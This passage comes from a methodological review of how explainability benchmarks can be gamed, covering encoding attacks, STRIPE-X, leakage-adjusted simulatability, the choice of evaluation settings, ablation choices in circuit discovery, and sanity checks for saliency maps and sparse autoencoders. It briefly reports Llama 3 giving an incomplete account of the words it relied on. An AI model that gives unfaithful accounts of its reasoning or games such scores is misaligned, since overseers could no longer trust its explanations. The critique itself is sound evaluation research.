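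The simpler attack divides each word's frequency in training reviews with the predicted label by its frequency in the other training reviews. It then highlights the words with the highest ratios in the review being explained. If the classifier outputs "positive", the explanation consists of the most typically positive words in the review, regardless of what led to the prediction.

The other attack uses the evaluator. An attacker with access to its weights can feed it the review one word at a time and highlight any word for which it outputs the label the classifier predicted. The evaluator's accuracy then matches the classifier's exactly, even with one-word explanations. Without the weights, an attacker can train substitutes, because the training data is public and the training procedure is simple. Hsia and colleagues trained four copies with different random seeds and used their combined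 votes to choose which words to highlight.

| Tokens highlighted | Evaluator accuracy, word counts | Evaluator accuracy, home-made copies |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 61.5% | 84.0% |
| 10 | 83.7% | 80.0% |
| 50 | 91.7% | 83.0% |
| 100 | 92.4% | 91.0% |

The classifier's accuracy on full reviews was 92.5%. EVAL-X detects the word-count attack at one token (a word or part of a word), where accuracy falls by 31 points. It does not detect the attack from 10 tokens upwards, and at 100 tokens accuracy is almost as high as on full reviews. With the copies, accuracy is much higher at one token, but it falls below the threshold at 10 and is above it again from 50.

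A single copy was less reliable than four. With 100 tokens, it averaged 83.4% and varied by about 10 points between evaluators. Some of what an attacker learns from one copy applies only to that copy, and voting filters out much of this.

Keeping the evaluator's weights secret therefore gives little protection if others can repeat its training, and none against the word-count attack, which needs only the labelled reviews.

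The attack with copies also benefits from the evaluator's mistakes. *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding* (Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath, 2024) gives an extreme example, in which the evaluator wrongly treats one pure-noise feature as proof of label 1 and another as proof of label 0. An explanation that shows whichever noise feature matches the label gets a perfect score. Real evaluators will have milder errors, but someone who tries every word in a review is likely to find some.

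A benchmark can at least withhold the true label from explanation methods. *Don't be fooled* (2023) shows that when a method uses the true label to compute an explanation, the explanation can leak that label and inflate the method's scores. Withholding the true label would not have stopped Hsia and colleagues, however, because they used only the predicted label.

### A formal definition of encoding

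It's less obvious that something has gone wrong in the word-count attack than in the full-stop case, because "superb" really is evidence that a review is positive. Puli and colleagues offer a definition that covers both cases.

They start from the fact that an explanation contains two pieces of information, the values of the selected features and the fact that the method selected those features and not others. Let $v$ be a set of features, $x_v$ their values, and $E_v$ an indicator that equals 1 when the method selects exactly $v$. The explanation is encoding if, for some selections that occur with positive probability, the label $y$ still depends on $E_v$ once we know the values:

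$$y \not\perp E_v \mid x_v = a$$

Someone who knows that the method chose these words can predict the label differently from someone who knows only that the review contains them.

For example, suppose the inputs are three fair coin flips, $a$, $b$ and $c$. If $c = 1$, the label equals $a$ with probability 0.9, and if $c = 0$, it equals $b$ with probability 0.9. The explanation shows $a$ when $c = 1$ and $b$ when $c = 0$, but never shows $c$. If we know only that $a = 1$, the label is 1 with probability 0.7. If we also know that the method showed $a$, then we know that $c = 1$, and the probability rises to 0.9. The explanation is therefore encoding, in the same way as the one that hid the troponin result.

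The definition also covers persuasive words that aren't the real evidence. In the review "My day was terrible, but the movie was not great," a method could infer from "not great" that the review is negative, then highlight "terrible" because that word signals a negative review more strongly, although it describes the day. The word-count attack can do the same, since it gets the label first and then picks the words most typical of it.

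Puli and colleagues then ask which scores can detect encoding. A weak detector gives its best possible score only to explanations that don't encode. A strong detector ranks every non-encoding explanation above every encoding one. They prove that ROAR and a related score, FRESH, are not even weak detectors. In the coin example, removing the feature the explanation shows leaves nothing that predicts the label, so the encoding explanation gets the best possible score on both.

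EVAL-X is a weak detector but not a strong one. Its score is the average log-probability that the evaluator gives to the correct label, so scores closer to zero are better. In the coin example, the best explanation shows $c$ together with the coin that matters, and scores about −0.33. The encoding explanation scores −0.44. A non-encoding explanation that always shows $c$ scores −0.69.

This ranking matters because benchmarks usually limit the length of explanations. If an explanation may show only one coin, the −0.33 option isn't available, and Puli and colleagues prove that the encoding explanation is then among the best under EVAL-X. When a length limit makes the top score unattainable, EVAL-X no longer guarantees that a non-encoding explanation will score highest.

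REAL-X has the same problem. In Jethani and colleagues' tests on synthetic datasets, REAL-X could select several features and always included the one that decided which others mattered. But when Puli and colleagues limited it to one feature on similar data, it left that feature out and matched the encoding explanation on at least 80% of inputs.

### A score that penalises encoding

Puli and colleagues' own score, STRIPE-X, subtracts a penalty from EVAL-X:

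$$\text{STRIPE-X} = \text{EVAL-X} - \alpha\,\mathbb{E}\left[I(E_v; y \mid x_v = a)\right]$$

The penalty term is the mutual information between the label and the method's choice, given the values shown. It measures how much the choice reveals about the label beyond those values, and it is zero exactly when the explanation doesn't encode. An explanation that doesn't encode scores at least $-H(y)$, where $H(y)$ is the entropy of the label (its uncertainty before seeing any input). A large enough $\alpha$ pushes the score of an encoding explanation below $-H(y)$.

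They tested this on images made of four patches. The label, "dog" or "cat", comes from either the upper or the lower animal photo, and a colour patch determines which. Higher is better for all three scores, and $-H(y)$ is −0.69.

| Explanation | Encodes? | ROAR | EVAL-X | STRIPE-X |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour patch and the photo that matters | No | 0.69 | −0.34 | −0.38 |
| Always the lower photo | No | 0.59 | −0.61 | −0.61 |
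| The photo that matters, without the colour | Yes | 0.69 | −0.41 | −0.87 |
| The patch that best supports the prediction | Yes | 0.69 | −0.41 | −1.30 |
| A position code | Yes | 0.51 | −0.69 | −5.95 |

Only STRIPE-X scores both honest explanations above all three encoding ones. It also detected encoding by a language model. Puli and colleagues asked Llama 3 to judge reviews such as "My day was resplendent and the movie was hollow", followed either by "That is it" or by an instruction to reverse the adjectives. They told the model to list every word it had relied on. On more than 70% of the reviews, it listed the adjective that applied to the film but not the sentence that determined which adjective applied. The STRIPE-X score was −2.78, far below the threshold.

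There seems to be no published attack on STRIPE-X, perhaps only because few people have tried. The proof leaves some room for one, because it requires a larger $\alpha$ for fainter leaks. Puli and colleagues used $\alpha = 20$ throughout, so for a label with two equally likely values, the proof doesn't cover explanations that leak less than about 0.035 nats, a twentieth of the label's entropy. A larger $\alpha$ would narrow this gap, but it would also magnify errors in estimating the penalty, so explanations that don't leak could score very badly. Both terms also rely on trained models, so an attacker could again try the trick with home-made copies.

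### Free-text explanations

An explanation in ordinary language can give away the answer without using a code. "The review is positive because the writer praises the acting" states the label in its first four words. In a benchmark where an observer predicts the model's output from the explanation, this sentence will score very well even if the reason it gives is false.

In *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020) designed a score, LAS, to correct for this. It measures how much explanations help the observer, separately for those that leak the answer and those that don't. They chose not to ban leaking because good explanations usually do it. They estimate that people's own explanations give away the answer about 85% of the time on CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions, and about 97% on SNLI, where the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from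 another.

The observer is a language model, T5-Base, which they train to predict the explained model's outputs. During training they randomly hide either the input or the explanation, so that the observer learns to use each alone. For each test example it then makes three predictions: from the input and the explanation together, from the input alone, and from the explanation alone. If the explanation alone is enough, the example goes in the leaking group. Within each group, the score is the observer's accuracy with both pieces minus its accuracy with the input alone, and

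$$\text{LAS} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\text{LAS}_{\text{leaking}} + \text{LAS}_{\text{non-leaking}}\right)$$

Suppose that 900 of 1,000 explanations leak the answer and raise accuracy by 5 points, while the other 100 do not leak it and lower accuracy by 10 points. The average gain is 3.5 points, but LAS is −2.5 because it gives the two groups equal weight.

The adjustment can reverse a ranking. On CommonsenseQA, one model's explanations let the observer predict its answers 92.3% of the time, compared with 90.1% for explanations written by people. After the adjustment, the model's explanations scored −1.3 and the human ones 14.7.

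Equal weighting works poorly when nearly all explanations leak. If 97% of explanations are in one group, the remaining 3% determine half of the score, which makes it noisy and lets an optimiser shift it by changing only a few explanations. Another weakness is that LAS tests for leaks using only the explanation itself. An explanation that reads "the second option is right" would count as non-leaking because an observer who can't see the options learns nothing from it, but an observer who can see them learns the answer. An explainer could get full credit this way without giving a reason.

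Hase and colleagues tried training models against a version of their LAS score, rewarding explanations that help the observer and penalising those that give away the answer on their own. Leaking fell from 85.6% to 75.2% for one model on CommonsenseQA, but with their more stable training method only one of four changes in LAS was statistically significant. This gives little reassurance that the score resists gaming, since the optimisation barely moved it in either direction.

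They also played the observer themselves on 600 examples. Their judgements of leaking correlated fairly well with T5's (0.53), but they found that 87 of the 214 explanations T5 classed as non-leaking did leak. The correlation for the gain from an explanation was weaker (0.29).

Replacing the score with human ratings would probably make the problem worse. When Hase and colleagues asked crowdworkers to rate explanations on a five-point scale, the ratings didn't correlate with LAS, and the best predictor of a high rating was whether the explanation gave away the answer.

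## How evaluation settings decide which method wins

The ways of raising a score described so far change the explanation, the model or both. The person running the evaluation can also change which method ranks first by changing only the evaluation settings. Removal-based scores have several such settings, and published papers use different values for them.

Wickstrøm, Höhne and Hedström (2024), in *From Flexibility to Manipulation*, compared three attribution methods on the MNIST digits: Saliency, which rates each pixel by how sensitive the output is to it; layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which traces the output back through the network's layers and divides it among the pixels; and KernelSHAP, a version of SHAP. When they replaced the deleted pixels with random noise, Saliency had the best deletion score (20.23, where lower is better) and LRP the worst (25.19). When they blurred the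 pixels instead, LRP was best (19.31) and Saliency second (22.96). Both replacements are common in the literature.

### Searching the settings for a winner

Wickstrøm and colleagues turn this sensitivity into a procedure for manipulating an evaluation. The evaluator first lists the settings that reviewers would accept, based on earlier papers. The researchers' list had three mask sizes (how many pixels to delete at each step), three ways to replace the deleted pixels (two kinds of noise, and blurring), and whether to normalise the importance numbers. That makes 18 combinations, few enough to try them all.

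The evaluator can then pick the setting that gives one method its best score, or the setting that most favours a chosen method $m$ over its rivals:

$$\max_{a \in A}\; F(e_m, a) - \sum_{m' \neq m} F(e_{m'}, a)$$

$A$ is the list of acceptable settings, and $F(e_m, a)$ is the score of method $m$'s explanation under setting $a$, with the sign chosen so that higher is better.

They ran the second kind of search in favour of each method on four image datasets. These are the methods that came first:

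| Dataset | Usual settings | Search favouring LRP | Search favouring Saliency | Search favouring KernelSHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Saliency | LRP | Saliency | Saliency |
| FashionMNIST | Saliency | Saliency | Saliency | Saliency |
| PneumoniaMNIST | LRP | LRP | Saliency | KernelSHAP |
| ImageNet | Saliency | Saliency | Saliency | Saliency |

On PneumoniaMNIST, a dataset of chest X-rays, the evaluator can make any of the three methods win. On FashionMNIST and ImageNet, Saliency stayed in first place in every search.

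The gains from improving one method's score in isolation look larger. For example, LRP's score on MNIST fell from 25.20 to 7.86. Part of this fall is probably a change of scale, because larger masks mean fewer deletion steps and the score appears to be a total over the steps, not an average. The comparisons in the table avoid this problem because all three methods share the same settings.

Wickstrøm and colleagues propose a defence called Mean Resilience Rank, which ranks the methods under every acceptable setting and averages the ranks. With three methods, first place counts as 0, second as 0.33 and third as 0.67. Saliency won on three of the four datasets under the usual settings, but it has the worst average rank on all four.

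Its averages on FashionMNIST and ImageNet were 0.44 and 0.41, so it must have come last under some settings that the searches did not select. The formula subtracts the rivals' total score regardless of which method comes first, so it can miss a change of winner. The table therefore probably understates how far an evaluator can move the rankings. However, the published ranks contain at least one error, since the three averages for PneumoniaMNIST add up to 0.91 and the formula should make them add up to 1.

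### What stands in for a deleted pixel

An image classifier needs a value for every pixel, so an evaluator can only delete a pixel by replacing its value with another, called a baseline. In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2024) tested more than 15 attribution methods on over 2,000 ImageNet images with ResNet50, varying only the baseline. They tried random noise, single values such as black or the average colour, local averages, shuffled pixels, and versions of the image that keep some of its frequencies. The methods' ranking by deletion score changed considerably from one baseline to the next.

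They argue that this would happen even with a very simple model. Suppose the model's output is a weighted sum of the pixel values,

$$f(x) = \sum_i w_i x_i + b$$

If the evaluator replaces pixel $i$ with the value $r$, the output falls by $(x_i - r)\,w_i$. The deletion score adds up the outputs after each step, and deleted pixels stay deleted. Deleting the pixels in order of how much each one lowers the output, largest drop first, therefore gives the lowest total.

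With a black baseline, $r = 0$ and the fall is $x_i w_i$. On a linear model, several methods rank the pixels by this quantity. They include Gradient-Input (the gradient times the pixel value), integrated gradients starting from a black image, Occlusion (which blanks one pixel at a time and records the drop), and RISE (which averages the output over many random masks). Picard and colleagues prove that these methods get the best possible deletion score. Saliency generally doesn't get the best score, because it uses $w_i$ alone.

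A different baseline can reverse the order. Suppose two pixels have weights 3 and 1 and values 0.6 and 1.0. Replacing each with black lowers the output by 1.8 and 1.0 respectively, so the best explanation ranks the first pixel higher. Replacing each with mid-grey, $r = 0.5$, lowers the output by 0.3 and 0.5, so the best explanation ranks the second higher. The same explanation therefore gets the best possible score with one baseline and the worst possible score with the other.

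A pixel's contribution depends on what we compare it with, so black and grey baselines give different but valid measures of it. The evaluator's choice of baseline gives an advantage to methods that use the same comparison. On this linear model, for example, integrated gradients starting from a grey image would be optimal for a grey baseline.

Picard and colleagues also consider a baseline that adds random noise between 0 and 1 to a pixel's original value. On average this changes the output by $w_i/2$, whatever the pixel's value, so the best order depends only on the weights. They conclude that Saliency and SmoothGrad (which averages gradients over noisy copies of the image) are optimal for this baseline.

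The direction of this second result seems wrong. Noise with a positive average raises the output wherever the weight is positive, so the lowest deletion score comes from disturbing the pixels with the most negative weights first, which is the reverse of Saliency's order. The general point still holds, because the best order under added noise differs from the best order under a black baseline.

### Why a stable ranking can still mislead

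On ResNet50, insertion's ranking of methods changed much less between baselines than deletion's did. But insertion starts from an image made entirely of the baseline. Picard and colleagues measured how unusual each partly restored image was by its distance from the nearest training image in the network's internal representation. On average, 80% of the insertion score came from images outside the training distribution, while most of the deletion score came from more normal ones. The stable ranking may mostly reflect which methods make an unusual image recognisable in the fewest steps. On a vision transformer, a classifier with a different architecture, the insertion ranking was slightly unstable too.

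A good baseline would remove the information in a pixel while keeping the image close to the training data. Among the existing baselines tested, those that removed more information also pushed images further from that data. Most weren't neutral either, since the network confidently predicted some class for an image made entirely of the baseline.

Filling deleted regions with a generative model gives more natural images but can restore the deleted evidence. Picard and colleagues give the example of a classifier that recognises huskies by the snow behind them. A faithful explanation highlights the snow, the evaluator deletes it, and the generative model fills the gap with more snow. The classifier's confidence barely changes, so the faithful explanation gets a bad score.

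They propose computing a separate baseline for each model by searching for an image that brings the inputs to the network's final layer as close to zero as possible. This gave a better trade-off than the existing baselines, though that doesn't settle which comparison an explanation should make. The resulting images differed greatly between models, and the search isn't guaranteed to find the best one. If a benchmark let entrants supply the model, it would also give them some control over the baseline.

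### What replaces the rest of the network

Circuit evaluations have the same problem, because the evaluator has to replace everything outside the circuit, and there are three common ways to do it. Zero ablation uses zeros, mean ablation uses activations averaged over a set of prompts, and resampling uses the activations the network produced on another prompt. MIB's counterfactual values are a version of resampling.

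With any of these, the components inside the circuit receive inputs they would not get in the intact network. In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) call this context distortion. They took two measurements of each circuit to test whether it can make a worse circuit score higher.

- Faithfulness, on 100 validation prompts, is how closely the circuit's output probabilities match the intact network's. They used KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions.
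- Held-out agreement, on 100 other prompts, is how often the circuit gives the same answer as the intact network. They always measured this with resampling, whichever ablation they used for faithfulness.

They compared only circuits of equal size, and called a pair misranked if the circuit with lower held-out agreement had higher faithfulness.

They started with published circuits and made variants by replacing anywhere from one component to 75% of them with components from outside the circuit. No discovery method produced these circuits, so the misrankings must come from the evaluation. They then compared the outputs of four discovery methods: edge attribution patching (EAP); EAP-IG, which adds integrated gradients; ACDC, which tests connections and prunes them; and Edge-SP, which learns which connections to keep. The table shows the share of pairs that faithfulness misranked.

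| Circuits compared | Resampling | Mean | Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edited, John-and-Mary task | 6.1% | 24.7% | 19.5% |
| Edited, Greater-Than | 4.4% | 6.2% | 53.4% |
| Edited, Docstring | 5.6% | 12.7% | 18.6% |
| Edited, Acronym | 7.8% | 20.2% | 33.8% |
| Found by EAP | 15.9% | 23.1% | 44.1% |
| Found by EAP-IG | 24.4% | 46.2% | 37.6% |
| Found by ACDC | 20.6% | 25.2% | 39.9% |
| Found by Edge-SP | 13.2% | 18.8% | 42.9% |

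The most extreme result is for Greater-Than, where GPT-2 small must complete a range of years with an end year later than the start. Held-out agreement on this task means giving any later year. Changing only the ablation used for the faithfulness score, from resampling to zero, raised misranking from 4.4% to 53.4%. In the misranked pairs, the circuit with the higher score was on average 25.5 percentage points worse on held-out prompts. However, mean ablation misranked more pairs than zero ablation on the John-and-Mary task and among the circuits from EAP-IG.

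The misranking rates for discovered circuits under resampling, between 13.2% and 24.4%, are less serious than they look because the average loss in the misranked pairs was only 0.9 to 2.0 points. With 100 test prompts, one point is a single prompt, so a different sample of prompts could reverse many of these pairs. Chance is much less likely to explain the zero-ablation results. Among the edited circuits in the table, 10,607 of 16,234 misrankings under zero ablation involved a loss of at least five points, compared with 333 of 2,879 under resampling.

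### Testing context distortion as the cause

To test their explanation, Geng and colleagues selected 100 pairs of circuits that faithfulness misranked on both the validation and held-out prompts, with a gap in held-out agreement of at least half a point. They restored some of the connections outside the circuits to their values in the intact network and kept the replacement values for the rest. In 96 pairs, they found a set of connections that corrected the ranking on the validation prompts and again on the held-out ones. In 60 pairs, restoring the inputs to about 5% of the eligible components was enough.

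This is good evidence that the replaced values affected the rankings, but the number 96 needs some caution because the search tried up to 50 sets of connections for each pair, which gives a close ranking many chances to flip. It would help to know how often the same search overturns a correct ranking. Geng and colleagues also acknowledge that restored values can give a circuit information it would not compute by itself, so they treat restoration as a diagnostic, not a replacement score.

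A more basic weakness is that held-out agreement is itself measured under an intervention. The 53.4% for Greater-Than strictly shows only that zero ablation and resampling often rank circuits differently. If Geng and colleagues had used zero ablation for the held-out measure, resampling might have looked unreliable instead.

They have some reasons to trust resampling. They tested it on ten models from InterpBench, a set of small models built to have known circuits, and those circuits gave the same answer as the full model on at least 97% of held-out tests. The published John-and-Mary circuit reached 99%. Agreement also generally fell as they swapped out more of a circuit's components. But the published circuit for Docstring, a task about completing Python documentation, reached only 34%, and several discovery methods beat it on average. Even perfect agreement would show only that a circuit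 gives the same answers as the model, and it might do so by a different mechanism.

### How tie-breaking can create a shared circuit

Researchers also compare circuits to see whether two networks solve a task in the same way, and they have to choose settings for those comparisons too. Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, trained networks to predict the next step of simple proofs in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. One network was ordinary, and another had 75% of its weights fixed at zero. They extracted circuits from both and listed the ten attention heads with the most connections in each circuit. They measured the overlap as the number of heads on both lists divided by the number on at least one.

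The overlap was 0.666, or about eight shared heads out of ten, but most of it came from how the software broke ties rather than from a common mechanism. Many heads had tied scores, and the software broke ties by head number, which followed the same order in both networks. When Sheng and Fu kept the same networks, circuits and scores but broke the ties at random, the overlap fell to 0.028, or about half a head. A separate analysis with no ties at the cut-off gave an overlap of 0.006, close to the 0.005 expected by chance.

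Claims about circuit size were less sensitive to evaluation settings. Sheng and Fu compared networks with three kinds of initial training, and their circuits ranked the same by size when they repeated the extraction or changed how they represented attention. For one type of circuit, the ranking changed when they tightened the limit on prediction error. Two extractions can also produce circuits of the same size with different components, so stable sizes don't show that researchers have found the same circuit.

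### Fixing the settings in advance

The simplest remedy is for a benchmark's organisers to choose the settings before anyone submits. Evaluators then can't run Wickstrøm and colleagues' search, which depends on changing the settings after seeing the results.

Holding the settings constant doesn't make them good ones. Geng and colleagues used a fixed resampling procedure and gave every circuit the same replacement prompts, but faithfulness still misranked some pairs. A benchmark that required zero ablation for Greater-Than would have given consistent but mostly uninformative results.

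Developers can also optimise their methods for fixed settings. In the linear example, a developer who knows that the benchmark uses grey as its baseline can start integrated gradients from grey and get the best possible deletion score. Keeping the test images private would not prevent this, because the developer only needs to know the baseline. The organisers should therefore at least justify the baseline by the comparison they want explanations to make, and check that the ranking stays the same when the baseline changes slightly.

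### Reporting the whole range of settings

Alternatively, an evaluator can report results for every reasonable setting, as Mean Resilience Rank does. This makes it harder to hide an unusual choice and shows readers when the winner depends on the settings, which results from a single setting can't do. Averaged over all four datasets, LRP's rank was 0.29 and KernelSHAP's was 0.31, with a large spread, so the evidence favours neither.

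Wickstrøm and colleagues point out that the work involved grows quickly with the number of methods and settings, and that someone still has to decide which settings are acceptable. This gives evaluators a new way to manipulate the results, by adding settings that suit a favoured method. Average ranks also depend on which methods are compared, so adding a method can change the order of the others.

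Averaging also gives bad settings the same weight as good ones. If zero ablation ranks Greater-Than circuits about as well as a coin flip, including it makes the average less accurate. Publishing the result for each setting and explaining any disagreement is safer than publishing only the average.

### Evaluation cards

In *Evaluation Cards for XAI Metrics*, Gipiškis and Kurasova (2026) propose a standard form to accompany any paper that introduces a new metric for explanations in explainable AI (XAI). They reviewed eleven surveys of the field and found that researchers often introduce metrics without saying what property the metrics measure or when the results are valid. The form has fields for this information and for the metric's assumptions, supporting evidence, known failures, and conflicts with other metrics. In one of them, researchers explain how a method could score highly without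 improving the property the metric is meant to measure.

Gipiškis and Kurasova filled out an example card for the deletion score. They list the assumption that the baseline is meaningful and note that results are very sensitive to the choice of baseline. Under "gaming risk", they describe an explanation that picks pixels whose removal makes the image look unnatural, so the model's confidence drops for the wrong reason. A reader who saw this card next to a deletion score would know to ask about the baseline.

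But the card describes a metric in general, and the manipulation by Wickstrøm and colleagues happens later, when someone applies an existing metric. The template has no field for the settings behind a particular result, or for whether high or low scores are better. The example card treats a high deletion score as good, although it is bad under the usual definition. The gaming-risk field also depends on the metric's inventors, who may not have thought of the best attack and have little reason to look for it.

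Sheng and Fu's recommendations for circuit studies address the first gap better, because they cover the choices behind each result. Sheng and Fu ask researchers to report which type of circuit they extracted, the extraction rule and its threshold, how they scored components and broke ties, how they represented attention, and what overlap to expect by chance. Knowing the tie-breaking rule would have been enough to make readers wary of the overlap of 0.666.

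Gipiškis and Kurasova suggest adding the cards to the reproducibility checklists that major conferences already use, starting with workshops. They do not test whether the cards change what researchers do.

### Several scores instead of one

Another common recommendation is to use more than one score. *Challenges in Explanation Quality Evaluation* (Schuff, Adel and colleagues, 2022) supports this with a study of the leaderboard for HotpotQA. In HotpotQA, systems answer questions from Wikipedia articles and select the sentences that support each answer. The leaderboard ranks systems by joint-F1, which combines answer accuracy with the overlap between the selected sentences and those that people had marked.

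Schuff and colleagues had 75 crowdworkers rate ten of the submitted systems, plus five artificial ones for comparison. They computed the correlation between joint-F1 and the ratings within a moving 12-month window of submissions. The correlation fell over time from moderately positive to weak, and became negative for some ratings. They describe this as an example of Goodhart's law, in which the score becomes less valid as developers optimise for it, and suggest that using several scores could have slowed the decline.

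The evidence for this is thin. The study covered ten systems over about three years, so each time window contains only a few, and each system had five raters. Later systems may also have been more alike in quality, which would weaken the correlation even if nobody was gaming the score. The ratings measured how useful and understandable the explanations seemed, so they provide little evidence about faithfulness. Still, the study is a rare attempt to track an explanation score on a real leaderboard over time, and it supports the paper's advice to recheck scores against human judgements periodically.

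Different scores often rank the same systems in contradictory ways. One system, S2G-large, ranked fourth among the ten real systems on joint-F1, third on users' ratings of usability, and last on a score for how well its answers matched the sentences it selected. An average would hide this disagreement, so Schuff and colleagues propose a leaderboard based on Pareto fronts. A system is on the first front if no other system is at least as good on every score and better on at least one. The second front contains the systems that meet the same test once the first front is removed, and so on.

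This avoids having to decide how much each score matters, but it makes the first front easier to reach. Schuff and colleagues acknowledge that a developer can get there by optimising a single score. In their own leaderboard built from human ratings, an artificial system that gave random answers with the correct supporting sentences shared first place with the best real systems. Adding more scores makes the problem worse, because more systems will be unbeaten on something.

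Using several scores also helps less when they share a weakness. Geng and colleagues repeated their comparisons with two other scores, both based on how strongly the circuit prefers correct answers to wrong ones. Among circuits that the discovery methods found in pretrained language models, KL divergence alone misranked about 29% of pairs on average across the three ablations. All three scores were wrong together in 8.5% of comparisons. Requiring them to agree would prevent most of the wrong verdicts but leave many pairs without a verdict. Adding similar scores would not easily remove the remaining errors, because all three use the same runs of the circuit with the same replaced values.

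Picard and colleagues tested 12 attribution methods with ten baselines and found that their ranking under Symmetric Relevance Gain also changed with the baseline. This metric subtracts the deletion score from the insertion score and was meant to depend less on the baseline. It had looked fairly stable in earlier tests, but those used a narrower set of baselines that left out the ones that remove the most information.

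## Checking a score with random and deliberately damaged explanations

A null control is a submission that contains no information about the model, such as a random choice of words. The evaluator scores it the same way as a serious explanation. If the two get similar scores, the benchmark can't rank serious explanations, because the points come from something other than knowledge of the model. If the null control scores much lower, its score is the benchmark's floor. Evaluators can also damage one part of a working explanation and see whether the score falls, which shows whether the score depends on that part.

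### Randomising the model

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) describes an early check of this kind. The evaluator uses the explanation method to make a heatmap for a trained image classifier, then replaces the classifier's weights with random numbers, one layer at a time from the output back to the input, and makes a new heatmap after each step. If the heatmap stays the same, it can't have been showing what the classifier learned.

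Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed, but guided backpropagation, which computes gradients but discards negative values on the way back through the network, failed. Its heatmaps hardly changed even when no trained weights remained, and they looked much like the output of an edge detector, a filter that outlines shapes without using a model. An outline of a bird seems a sensible explanation for the label "bird", so looking at the heatmaps would not have revealed the problem.

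For two other methods, integrated gradients and gradient times input, Adebayo and colleagues found that the heatmaps stayed similar as the weights became random if they ignored the signs of the importance numbers. When they kept the signs, the correlation fell to zero almost as soon as they randomised the top layers. Gradient times input gives a black pixel an importance of zero whatever the weights are, and so do integrated gradients that start from a black image. Most pixels in MNIST images are black, so every heatmap from these methods has the shape of the digit.

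Later papers found more settings that affect the test's results. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) showed that the results depend on the images. It used images containing two objects, only one of which determined the label. Guided backpropagation passed on these images because it highlighted the right object and its heatmaps looked clearly different from those for a random network. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) noted that the results also depend on how the weights are randomised. The test is still in use, and in *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) the heatmaps before and after randomisation were more similar on one measure of correlation than on another.

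Guided backpropagation passed on two-object images but failed on ordinary photographs, where it gave nearly the same heatmap for a trained network and a random one. A method that fails on one type of image may therefore not fail on others.

Passing proves very little. A method could seed a random number generator with the network's weights and return the noise as a heatmap. It would pass, because any change to the weights would completely change the heatmap.

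### Testing descriptions of features

Null controls have recently had the most effect on the evaluation of sparse autoencoders (SAEs). A common evaluation method is automated interpretability scoring, in which one language model describes a feature and another uses the description to predict when the feature fires. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) used this method.

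1. They picked 200 of the SAE's features at random, leaving out any that almost never fire.
2. For each feature, they collected up to 15 texts that activate it most strongly, and GPT-4o-mini wrote a short description of what the texts have in common.
3. They put together 100 test texts, half of which activate the feature.
4. A separate GPT-4o-mini read the description and predicted which of the 100 texts activate the feature.

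The score is the share of correct predictions, so guessing gets about 0.5. In one variant, "fuzzing", the evaluator marks words in each text, and the language model judges whether the marks are on the words where the feature fired. In an older variant, "simulation", the model predicts how strongly the feature fires, which takes much more compute.

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested whether such scores can distinguish a trained language model from one that has learned nothing. They trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on several randomised versions of each. One version replaced every weight with a random number, keeping the mean and variance of the originals. Another kept only the trained embeddings, the vectors that represent words as they enter and leave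 the network. A third used Pythia's weights from before training.

In the largest model, the fuzzing scores for the trained and randomised versions overlapped, while in the smallest models they were further apart. Heap and colleagues also ran a harsher control, feeding the trained model fresh random noise in place of each word's vector. The fuzzing scores were then close to chance, so the score does fall when there is nothing to describe.

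A random network still turns the same word into a similar vector each time, so the SAE can find very easily described features, such as ones that fire on "trainers" or "papers". With fresh noise, no word has a consistent vector. To check this, Heap and colleagues measured how widely each feature's activity was spread over different words. The spread grew in later layers of the trained model, while features in the randomised models tended to stay tied to one or a few words. Only the trained model had features that fired on many different words and still had accurate descriptions.

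The score isn't exactly wrong, because "the word 'papers'" accurately describes a feature in a random network. Heap and colleagues accept that the SAE may be faithfully describing the simple things such a network does. But a high average isn't evidence that the SAE has found concepts the model learned. A random network is a suitable null control for that claim, but not for the narrower claim that the descriptions are accurate.

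### Random parts inside the SAE

Korznikov and colleagues kept the trained language model and randomised parts of the SAE. An SAE has two halves. For an activation vector $x$,

$$z = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

The encoder computes which features fire and how strongly ($z$), using a function $\sigma$ that leaves most features at zero. The decoder gives each feature a direction and adds up the directions of the active features to rebuild the activation ($\hat{x}$).

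One restricted version had a random decoder that training could not change, and another had a random encoder. In the third, "soft-frozen" version, each decoder direction could move only while its cosine similarity to its random starting direction stayed at 0.8 or above.

They compared these with a fully trained SAE on four measures. Explained variance measures how well the SAE rebuilds the activations. Sparse probing picks the features that best indicate a concept, such as the language of a text, and measures how well a simple classifier can detect the concept from those features alone. Causal editing uses a test called RAVEL, which changes features to make the model state, for example, that Paris is in Japan but that people there still speak French. The score averages success at changing the first fact and preserving the second. The fourth measure was automated interpretability, on which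 the fully trained SAE scored 0.90 and the soft-frozen one 0.88.

These are the other results for one SAE design on a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B, averaged over three runs:

| SAE | Explained variance | Probing, one feature | Probing, five features | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.849 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.723 | 0.728 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.797 | 0.554 |
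| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.731 | 0.641 |

Korznikov and colleagues conclude that the restricted versions match fully trained SAEs, citing scores of 0.69 against 0.72 for probing and 0.73 against 0.72 for editing. But these scores come from the best restricted version for each measure, and no single version did well on all of them. Across two language models and two SAE designs, the fully trained SAE was significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on one-feature probing and 20 of 30 on editing. So training usually helps, but much less than one would expect if these scores mainly measured what the SAE had learned.

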